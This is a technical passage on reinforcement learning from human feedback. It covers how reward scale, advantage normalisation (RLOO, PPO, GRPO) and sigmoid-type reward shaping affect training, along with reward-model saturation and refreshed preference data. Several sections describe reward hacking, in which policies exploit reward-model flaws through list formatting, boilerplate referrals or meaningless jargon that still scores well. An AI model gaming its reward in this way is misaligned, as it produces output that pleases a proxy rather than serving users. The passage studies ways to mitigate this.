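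The best achievable gain followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this quantity rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. In theory, the gain is at most on the order of √min(K, log M) for a KL divergence of K, so the useful amount of divergence grows with log M. To leading order, ten times the data supports about 2.3 more nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A developer who retrains the reward model and keeps the old β can exceed the useful divergence simply because the new scores are further apart.

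The exact form of the law is less certain than its slow growth. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well as the law, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### What each algorithm removes from the reward

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so N alone sets the strength of the selection. The usual formula for its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 8 nats at N = 8,192 for any reward scale.

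Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores. The algorithm multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by an advantage, an estimate of how much better the response was than expected. Algorithms differ mainly in how they turn rewards into advantages.

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. This removes the prompt's offset but keeps the scale, so tripling the rewards triples the advantages. PPO instead subtracts the output of a critic, a second network trained to estimate the expected reward, which removes the offset as far as the critic has learned it.

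Many implementations then whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Whether this cancels a factor common to all the rewards depends on whether the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward or makes it a separate term in the loss. Lambert notes that both conventions exist. Many PPO and RLOO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward before whitening. Whitening then rescales reward and penalty together, so tripling the scores still makes the reward three times as important relative to the penalty. Whitening fixes the size of the reward relative to β only if the penalty is a separate term in the loss.

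Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardises the rewards within the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO's normalization removes the reward scale separately for each prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference is left, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10.

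| Use of the reward | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Everything except the order | The order |
| RLOO | Each prompt's offset | All differences in scale |
| Group average, then batch whitening, separate KL penalty | Each prompt's offset and the common scale | Differences in scale between prompts |
| GRPO, separate KL penalty | Each prompt's offset and scale | Relative gaps within a prompt |

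GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which gives a group of near-ties about as much weight as a group with clear differences. Small random errors in the scores therefore get full weight. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *REINFORCE++* that the advantage explodes when all the responses to a prompt get similar rewards. However, only the multiplier (one over the standard deviation) explodes, since the advantage in a group of G responses cannot exceed √(G − 1), or about 1.7 for four responses.

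*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the resulting imbalance a question-level difficulty bias and removes the division in a variant named Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the size of the bias for right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO gives more than twice as much weight to a small improvement on a prompt solved 5% or 95% of the time as to the same improvement on a prompt solved half the time, while Dr. GRPO weights them equally. But with a learned reward model, removing the division also brings back differences in reward scale between prompts.

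### What survives the normalisation

Linear rescaling cannot correct reward gaps that the reward model has stretched unevenly between responses to the same prompt. Suppose three responses should receive rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the reward model gives the best one 6. The gaps are then 1 and 5 instead of 1 and 1, and linear rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so the second remains five times as large as the first.

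| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| | | |
| 0 | −3.5 | −0.89 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.51 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 1.40 |

The responses rank in the same order in both cases, so best-of-N would pick the same one. In reinforcement learning, however, the middle response goes from neutral to discouraged. GRPO limits the size of the effect but doesn't remove it. If the inflated response got its score from a superficial feature, such as a polite tone, the update favours that feature and discourages an acceptable answer.

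Whitening over a batch also leaves some prompts with more weight than others. For example, a batch might have 100 prompts with two responses each. On 95 prompts the responses are 1 point apart, and on the other five the reward model has inflated the gap to 10. After subtracting each prompt's average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, the ordinary responses have advantages of ±0.41 and the inflated ones ±4.1. The five inflated prompts supply 34% of the total absolute advantage. Without them, the advantages on the ordinary prompts would have been ±1. GRPO would give all 100 prompts equal weight.

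Hu and colleagues favour whitening across the batch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preference pairs. Their method sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO and RLOO sampled four.

| Method | Arena Hard score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ (batch whitening) | 46.7 | 832 |
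| GRPO | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 44.6 | 866 |

With GRPO, both the reward and the KL divergence rose faster. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model, but GRPO's final score was as good as theirs, so the evidence for exploitation is weak. One would expect both to rise faster if GRPO's normalisation made the reward larger relative to the KL penalty, but the methods also differ in how they estimate the KL divergence and where they apply it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

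REINFORCE++ looks risky for Bradley-Terry scores when it samples a single response per prompt. There is no group average to subtract, so each prompt's arbitrary offset stays in the advantage. The offset adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it, because its effect averages out over the responses the policy might have written. A second version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group average before whitening over the batch.

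### Transforming the reward before the policy sees it

A developer can also compress high scores after the reward model is finished. Two methods compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt, whose score is r_ref:

Log-sigmoid: u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Sigmoid: u = σ(r − r_ref)

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the first from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference response, which under the Bradley-Terry model has probability σ(r − r_ref). They want the policy to favour responses in proportion to that probability raised to the power 1/β:

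π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · σ(r(y) − r_ref)^(1/β)

The KL-regularised optimum has exp(u/β) in that place, so the two match when u is the logarithm of the probability.

The log-sigmoid reward is the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair in which the policy's response beats the reference. Its slope is therefore the same gradient weight, σ(r_ref − r), which approaches zero as r rises far above r_ref. The slope of the sigmoid reward is σ(r − r_ref)·σ(r_ref − r), which approaches zero when r is far above or far below r_ref.

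| Score relative to the reference | Slope of log-sigmoid | Slope of sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |

Improving a response that scores far below the reference raises its log-sigmoid reward almost as much as its raw reward, but barely raises its sigmoid reward. Once a response scores far above the reference, further improvement adds almost nothing to either.

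Wang and colleagues illustrate why that could be desirable. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw scores increase the second response's probability relative to the first tenfold from its value under the reference policy. The log-sigmoid reward increases it by only 1%. The tenfold shift follows from correct scores, so it would occur even without miscalibration. But a learned reward model is unlikely to distinguish 99% from 99.9% reliably, so much of the shift would reflect noise in its scores.

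### Evidence for the log-sigmoid reward

The reference score must be demanding but still within the policy's reach. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. For harmlessness, they used the scores of variations of "I can't answer that".

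One experiment used half of Anthropic's helpfulness or harmlessness data to train a reward model with 220 million parameters, and the other half to train a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO. This was repeated for many values of β, and the policies were judged by a larger reward model and by a prompted PaLM 2 model. At every KL divergence, the policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward won more often under both judges. They also produced fewer very high and very low scores, and they relied less on two known shortcuts, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

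The comparison is at equal KL divergence, so a smaller reward scale can't explain the gain, and the shape of the transformation must have helped. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one and could share some of its errors, but the PaLM 2 judge, which was not trained on that data for this purpose, gave the same result.

Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected from the formula for the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference, equivalent to setting r_ref = 0 for every prompt, produced a worse policy than using the raw scores. Because the offset of each prompt's scores is arbitrary, the transformed reward saturates on some prompts before the policy has learned anything and never saturates on others.

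The method also helps when several reward models score the same response. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second response's very high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The sum of the log-sigmoid rewards favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1.

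### Evidence for the sigmoid reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) proposes the sigmoid version and calls it Preference as Reward. The reference responses come from the starting model, so training begins near a difference of zero, where the sigmoid's slope is steepest. The method averages over ten reference responses by default, though a single one worked about as well.

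Each policy started as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and was trained with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with β = 0.005. The reward model had a pairwise accuracy of about 70%. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and graded answers on MT-Bench.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
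|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the policy's reward kept climbing while its win rate fell. In one example, the policy answered a request for slides on aerospace chips with a meaningless string of technical words. This is extreme overoptimisation, and the weak KL penalty clearly contributed. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score, the reward fell and the win rate improved.

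The table fits the equivalence between reward scale and β well. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 is a linear change at any given moment, so in theory it only raises the effective β, although the match is not exact because the running minimum and maximum shift during training. Yet this rescaling raised the win rate from 0.1% to 67.0%, and the curved shape of the sigmoid added only another 3.8 points. Standardised scores, which typically span several units, failed. Most of the gain over the raw score could therefore come from a smaller reward scale, which has the same effect as a larger β.

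The same reasoning may explain why the log-sigmoid did poorly here and well in the earlier study. Most of the starting model's responses score below the 85th percentile, where the log-sigmoid's slope is between 0.5 and 1, while the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. At a fixed β, the log-sigmoid therefore rewarded the same increase in score at least twice as much on these responses. Retuning β for each reward would show how much of the difference in performance remains.

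The sigmoid's shape does seem to matter in longer runs. In a second epoch, the win rate fell for the policy trained on linearly rescaled scores but stayed high for the one trained with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues also found that the preference probability σ(r − r_ref) tracked the judge's win rates only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, higher scores did not reliably indicate better responses. The policy can gain at most 0.2 more reward past that point with the sigmoid, but an unlimited amount with the raw score.

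With other models, the benefit varied. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO collapsed on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B when the reward was the raw score, but not when it was passed through the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that a developer can stop training later without losing the gains.

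The sigmoid helped less under GRPO. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid, while Qwen3-4B finished slightly higher with the raw score, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO's lack of a critic, since large and variable rewards make a critic hard to train. GRPO's normalisation is another likely reason, because it cancels any change in the scale of a prompt's rewards. In groups of two it would cancel the sigmoid's effect entirely, because the normalised rewards would depend only on which response scored higher, and the sigmoid does not change that.

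### The cost of a second saturation

Both transformations depend on the reward scale they are meant to control. Suppose a response should beat the reference 75% of the time. A calibrated model scores it 1.10 points above the reference, where the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.25. If the model's scores are three times too far apart, it scores the response 3.3 points above, where the slope is only 0.036. An overconfident reward model therefore makes the policy stop improving too early, so calibration matters more here than for best-of-N.

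The compression also shrinks real and spurious differences alike. Two responses that score 5 and 6 points above the reference are 1 point apart in raw score but only 0.0042 apart after either transformation. This does little harm if the reward model can't reliably tell such responses apart, but if one contains the correct answer and the other a small mistake, nearly all of the extra reward for avoiding the mistake disappears. The effect of the remaining gap depends on β. At β = 0.005, the KL-regularised optimum still multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other by 2.3. GRPO can also undo the compression. When every response in a group scores far above the reference, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of their transformed rewards widens the gaps again, including those that are only noise.

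## What the policy loses when fine distinctions are undertrained

As a policy improves, more of its responses are good, so further progress depends on the reward model's ability to tell good responses apart. Saturation could weaken that ability, because a pair adds little more to training once the reward model orders it confidently. Some steps of this argument have more support than others.

| Step | Support |
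|---|---|
| The gradient weight fades on confidently ordered pairs | Follows from the loss |
| The reward model therefore learns too little about what separates good responses | Inferred |
| An improving policy writes more high-scoring responses | Measured |
| Reward models order high-scoring responses less accurately | Measured, but with several possible causes |
| Small reward differences slow the policy down | Proved under simplifying assumptions and measured in small models |

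### How an obvious difference can hide a subtle one

A pair of good responses with similar scores is not saturated, so the harm must come from pairs where an obvious difference hides a subtle one.

Suppose a reward model scores responses by adding up two qualities, organisation and correctness, with weights a and b. In many training pairs, the preferred response has both qualities and the rejected one has neither, so Δ = a + b. If the model has already learned a = 5 from other data and b is still 0, the gradient for b has magnitude σ(−5) = 0.0067. In a pair of well-organised responses that differ only in correctness, the magnitude is 0.5. The model would need about 75 pairs that differ in both qualities to learn as much about correctness as it does from one pair that differs only in correctness.

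The risk is greatest when close pairs are rare or when their hidden states nearly coincide, which shrinks their gradients even without saturation. If close pairs are plentiful, the reward model learns b from them directly, and saturation even helps by removing competition from the easy pairs.

### Why small reward differences slow the policy

Consider a policy that can write only two responses and writes the first with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is the log-odds. Its expected reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂, and the gradient with respect to θ is

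p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, picks the better one with probability p, and is trained by gradient flow on expected reward. At p = 0.5, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the better response is 0.25 if the reward gap is 1, and 0.025 if the gap is 0.1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 13 units of time with the larger gap and 133 with the smaller one.

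The reward variance is the variance of the reward over the policy's possible responses to one prompt. In this example, it is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)², which is low when the scores are close or when the policy almost always produces the same response. The policy can therefore learn very little from a reward model that scores two responses far apart if the policy rarely produces one of them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version for language models. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

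V^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The result holds however accurate the reward model is, and it limits growth in both the true reward and the reward used for training. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new part of the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly afterwards, because the higher derivatives are small too.

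The theorem gives a lower bound on training time, so low variance guarantees slow progress, but progress can still be slow when variance is high. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

For simplified policies with a separate parameter for every response, Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders every pair correctly can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can make it fast, provided that it gives a much higher score to one good response. They also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. If each model gives a much higher score to a different good response, each works well only for policies that already produce that response often enough. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model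 is always optimal.

### Accuracy and variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of prompts whose training pair came from the policy itself instead of from UltraFeedback's existing responses. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with the differences between its scores compressed but the ranking of responses unchanged. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring their variance.

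| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

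The compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, even ArmoRM itself raised it more slowly than one of the models trained to imitate ArmoRM. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imitating models and sometimes fell, as expected from overoptimisation. The more accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

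After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. It correlated most strongly with an average of the two, at 0.94. These correlations appear to rest on only six reward models, and the compressed one accounts for much of the negative correlation. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so their effects can't be separated. The compressed model provides clearer evidence because it differs from ArmoRM only in how far apart its scores are.

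The choice of pairs also affected the variance across the five models. Replacing UltraFeedback pairs with the policy's own pairs doubled it, from 0.314 to 0.630. All five models were trained with the same loss, so the experiment does not measure how much saturation reduces the variance.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The one with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise as much. *RewardBench 2* similarly found that PPO performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

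### Why a larger scale is not a remedy

Scale drift that multiplies every reward by c multiplies the reward variance by c², but this doesn't necessarily make the reward model better for training the policy. In the two-response example, multiplying the rewards by ten raises the gradient for a gap of 0.1 from 0.025 to 0.25, but it also weakens the KL penalty as much as dividing β by ten would.

Raising the learning rate tenfold would speed up plain gradient ascent as much as making the rewards ten times larger, without weakening the penalty. Adam cancels much of the speedup from larger rewards.

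Multiplying rewards by a constant doesn't make the reward model more informative, since it enlarges errors as much as real differences. Razin and colleagues warn that when reward variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from samples, and scaling the rewards amplifies that noise. In preliminary runs, multiplying the rewards did not change their results.

Their normalised measure captures how far apart the policy's own responses score relative to the model's overall range of scores. Scale drift can reduce this relative separation. If further training widens the gap between good and bad responses from 5 to 10 while two good responses stay 1 point apart, the raw variance among good responses is unchanged, but the gap between them is half as large after rescaling to a common range.

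Razin and colleagues suggest a larger margin during reward-model training as another way to raise the reward variance. A constant target margin would mostly widen all the reward gaps together, so normalisation could remove much of its effect. The margin would help more if it kept the obvious pairs contributing gradient long enough for the model to learn the subtle differences they also contain.

Extra variance can do harm if it doesn't reflect quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N when the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two normal distributions. Suppose correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger spread, σ_w > σ_c. Accuracy then rises with N at first and later falls, because the highest score among many responses increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. The turning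 point is roughly at

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

When the means are 1 point apart and the spreads are 1.0 and 0.7, N* is about 260. If the reward model separates the means by only 0.5 points, N* falls to about 4, although the formula is only a rough guide at such small values. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves N* unchanged, so only better separation relative to the spread raises N*.

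### What normalisation within a group changes

With GRPO's normalisation, a small reward gap no longer leads directly to a small update. In the two-response example with groups of two, the expected gradient at p = 0.5 is 0.25 whether the gap is 0.1 or 1.

This holds only if the scores contain no errors. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model then orders the two responses correctly 92% of the time when the true gap is 1, but only 56% of the time when it is 0.1.

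| True gap | Correct order | Expected gradient, no errors | Expected gradient, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.25 | 0.028 |

With the smaller gap, 44% of the updates go in the wrong direction and cancel most of the progress. If the responses are equally good, GRPO still makes a full-sized update that is pure noise, while RLOO's update is small when the reward model's errors are small. A reward model that has learned too little about good responses therefore tends to cause slow learning under RLOO and noisy learning under GRPO.

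Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, try to speed up GRPO by adjusting the rewards in each group. Their method maximises the variance of the rewards while preserving their average, keeping them within a fixed range and never reversing the order of two responses. GRPO's normalisation would cancel a linear stretch, so any benefit must come from changing the relative spacing of the rewards.

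The solution moves nearly all the rewards to the ends of the range. For four equally likely responses with rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted rewards are 0, 0.4, 1 and 1. The variance rises from 0.035 to 0.18, and Yang and colleagues report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. But the two best responses are now tied, which removes the distinction that a strong policy most needs, and the doubtful gap between the second and third responses grows from 0.1 to 0.6.

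### How well reward models order strong responses

Errors among the best responses harm a well-optimised policy most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) shows this for the KL-regularised optimum. The paper measures each response's true quality by its percentile among the starting policy's responses, and allows the reward model to assign the wrong percentile. The optimal policy weights a response with assigned percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, by exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, responses assigned to the top tenth get 63% of the probability, and those assigned to the bottom tenth get less than 0.01%.

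If the reward model reverses the order within the top tenth of responses, the policy's average true percentile falls from 90 to 89 at β = 0.1, and from 99 to 91 at β = 0.01, where the policy has moved further from its starting point. Reversing the order within the bottom tenth has almost no effect at either setting. The calculation doesn't cover responses that are in the right order but scored too close together.

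*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward-model accuracy dropped when both responses in a pair scored above a threshold, and dropped further as the threshold rose. The final reward model was 74% accurate on responses from early models, 70% on the best of several samples, and 67% on responses from policies already trained with RLHF. The paper gives three possible causes: good responses may differ more subtly, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, which makes the pair harder to order.

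None of these causes requires saturation, and a similar drop appears in rewards that don't come from the Bradley-Terry loss. Zhang and colleagues tested rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks for each response. The rubrics agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on 66% to 70% of response pairs from a weak model but only 40% to 49% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the lower figures don't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. Rubrics have trouble with subtle differences even though saturation can't affect them, so low accuracy on strong pairs is not by itself evidence of saturation.

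The same difficulty applies to Skywork's released reward model, which ordered only 47.8% of RM-Bench's hard pairs correctly. NormBT's gain in best-of-N selection doesn't answer the question either, because NormBT doesn't change the logistic factor.

Simply adding pairs from a stronger model may not help. Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models for medical questions, using pairs from the starting policy, from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from both. They trained a policy with each reward model and measured its win rate against Qwen3-8B and its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

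| Training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training the reward model on pairs from Gemini alone made the policy worse. Adding those pairs to the policy's own raised the win rate but not the benchmark score, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned superficial features that the judge favours. The reward models trained for ten epochs on about 5,000 pairs from each source, so they probably saturated and memorised labels, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of either from the effects of the difference in style between Gemini and the policy.

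### Refreshing the preference data

A developer can also collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and update the reward model. This adds close pairs of good responses, and these pairs have large gradient weights. It also reduces distribution shift, the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the policy now generates. The experiments below change the data without comparing different losses on it, so they can't separate these two benefits.

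The Anthropic researchers tested refreshed data without increasing the size of the dataset. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early responses. They trained the other on about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 of best-of-several samples, and 15,000 of responses from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model, so the benefit didn't come from a larger dataset.

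Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of data collection, reward-model training and PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold reward model labelled 1,000 new pairs. After the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round it stayed positive, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs, so fresh data helped without any increase in quantity.

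Training on all the pairs collected so far worked best, but this both added fresh data and increased the amount of data up to fourfold. The gains shrank after three rounds, and the reward model's scores still diverged from the gold model's at high KL divergence. The gold model supplied every label, so there was no label noise from human annotators. Each round trained the reward model for five epochs on a small dataset, so saturation may have occurred throughout.

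In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy together after every 64 comparisons. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices by sampling each one from its Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels included natural disagreement. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match conventional training on 200,000.

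That method samples 16 responses per prompt and requests a label for the pair on which 100 versions of the reward head disagree most about the preference probability. When every version gives a pair 99%, they barely disagree, so the method avoids requesting labels for pairs that would be saturated. Choosing pairs this way gave better results than updating both models together on randomly chosen pairs. But the heads also tend to disagree on unfamiliar responses, so the improvement could come from better coverage rather than larger gradients.

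Asghari and colleagues also avoid using the raw score to train the policy. Their learning signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats another response, minus one half, plus a small constant that keeps training stable. Like the sigmoid reward, this signal levels off at wide score gaps, so inflated margins have little extra influence. Some updates pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between these two is on average about three times as wide as the gap between two random responses. The wider gap strengthens the signal without changing the reward scale.

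Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to do without new labels, which are expensive. They observed that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a whole group of responses late in training, when the responses become more alike. Their method feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model and keeps training the score head on the responses it scores highest and lowest, as if people had labelled them. The method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0% over plain RLOO.

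Training on the model's own ranking can widen the gap between two scores but provides no evidence that their order is right. The method also adds a term meant to spread out the scores within a group, but it first divides the scores by their standard deviation. Stretching all the gaps equally therefore leaves the term unchanged, and the model can lower it only by changing the relative sizes of the gaps, for example by making one response stand out from the rest. If the reward model has never learned what makes one good response better than another, that response may stand out for the wrong reason.
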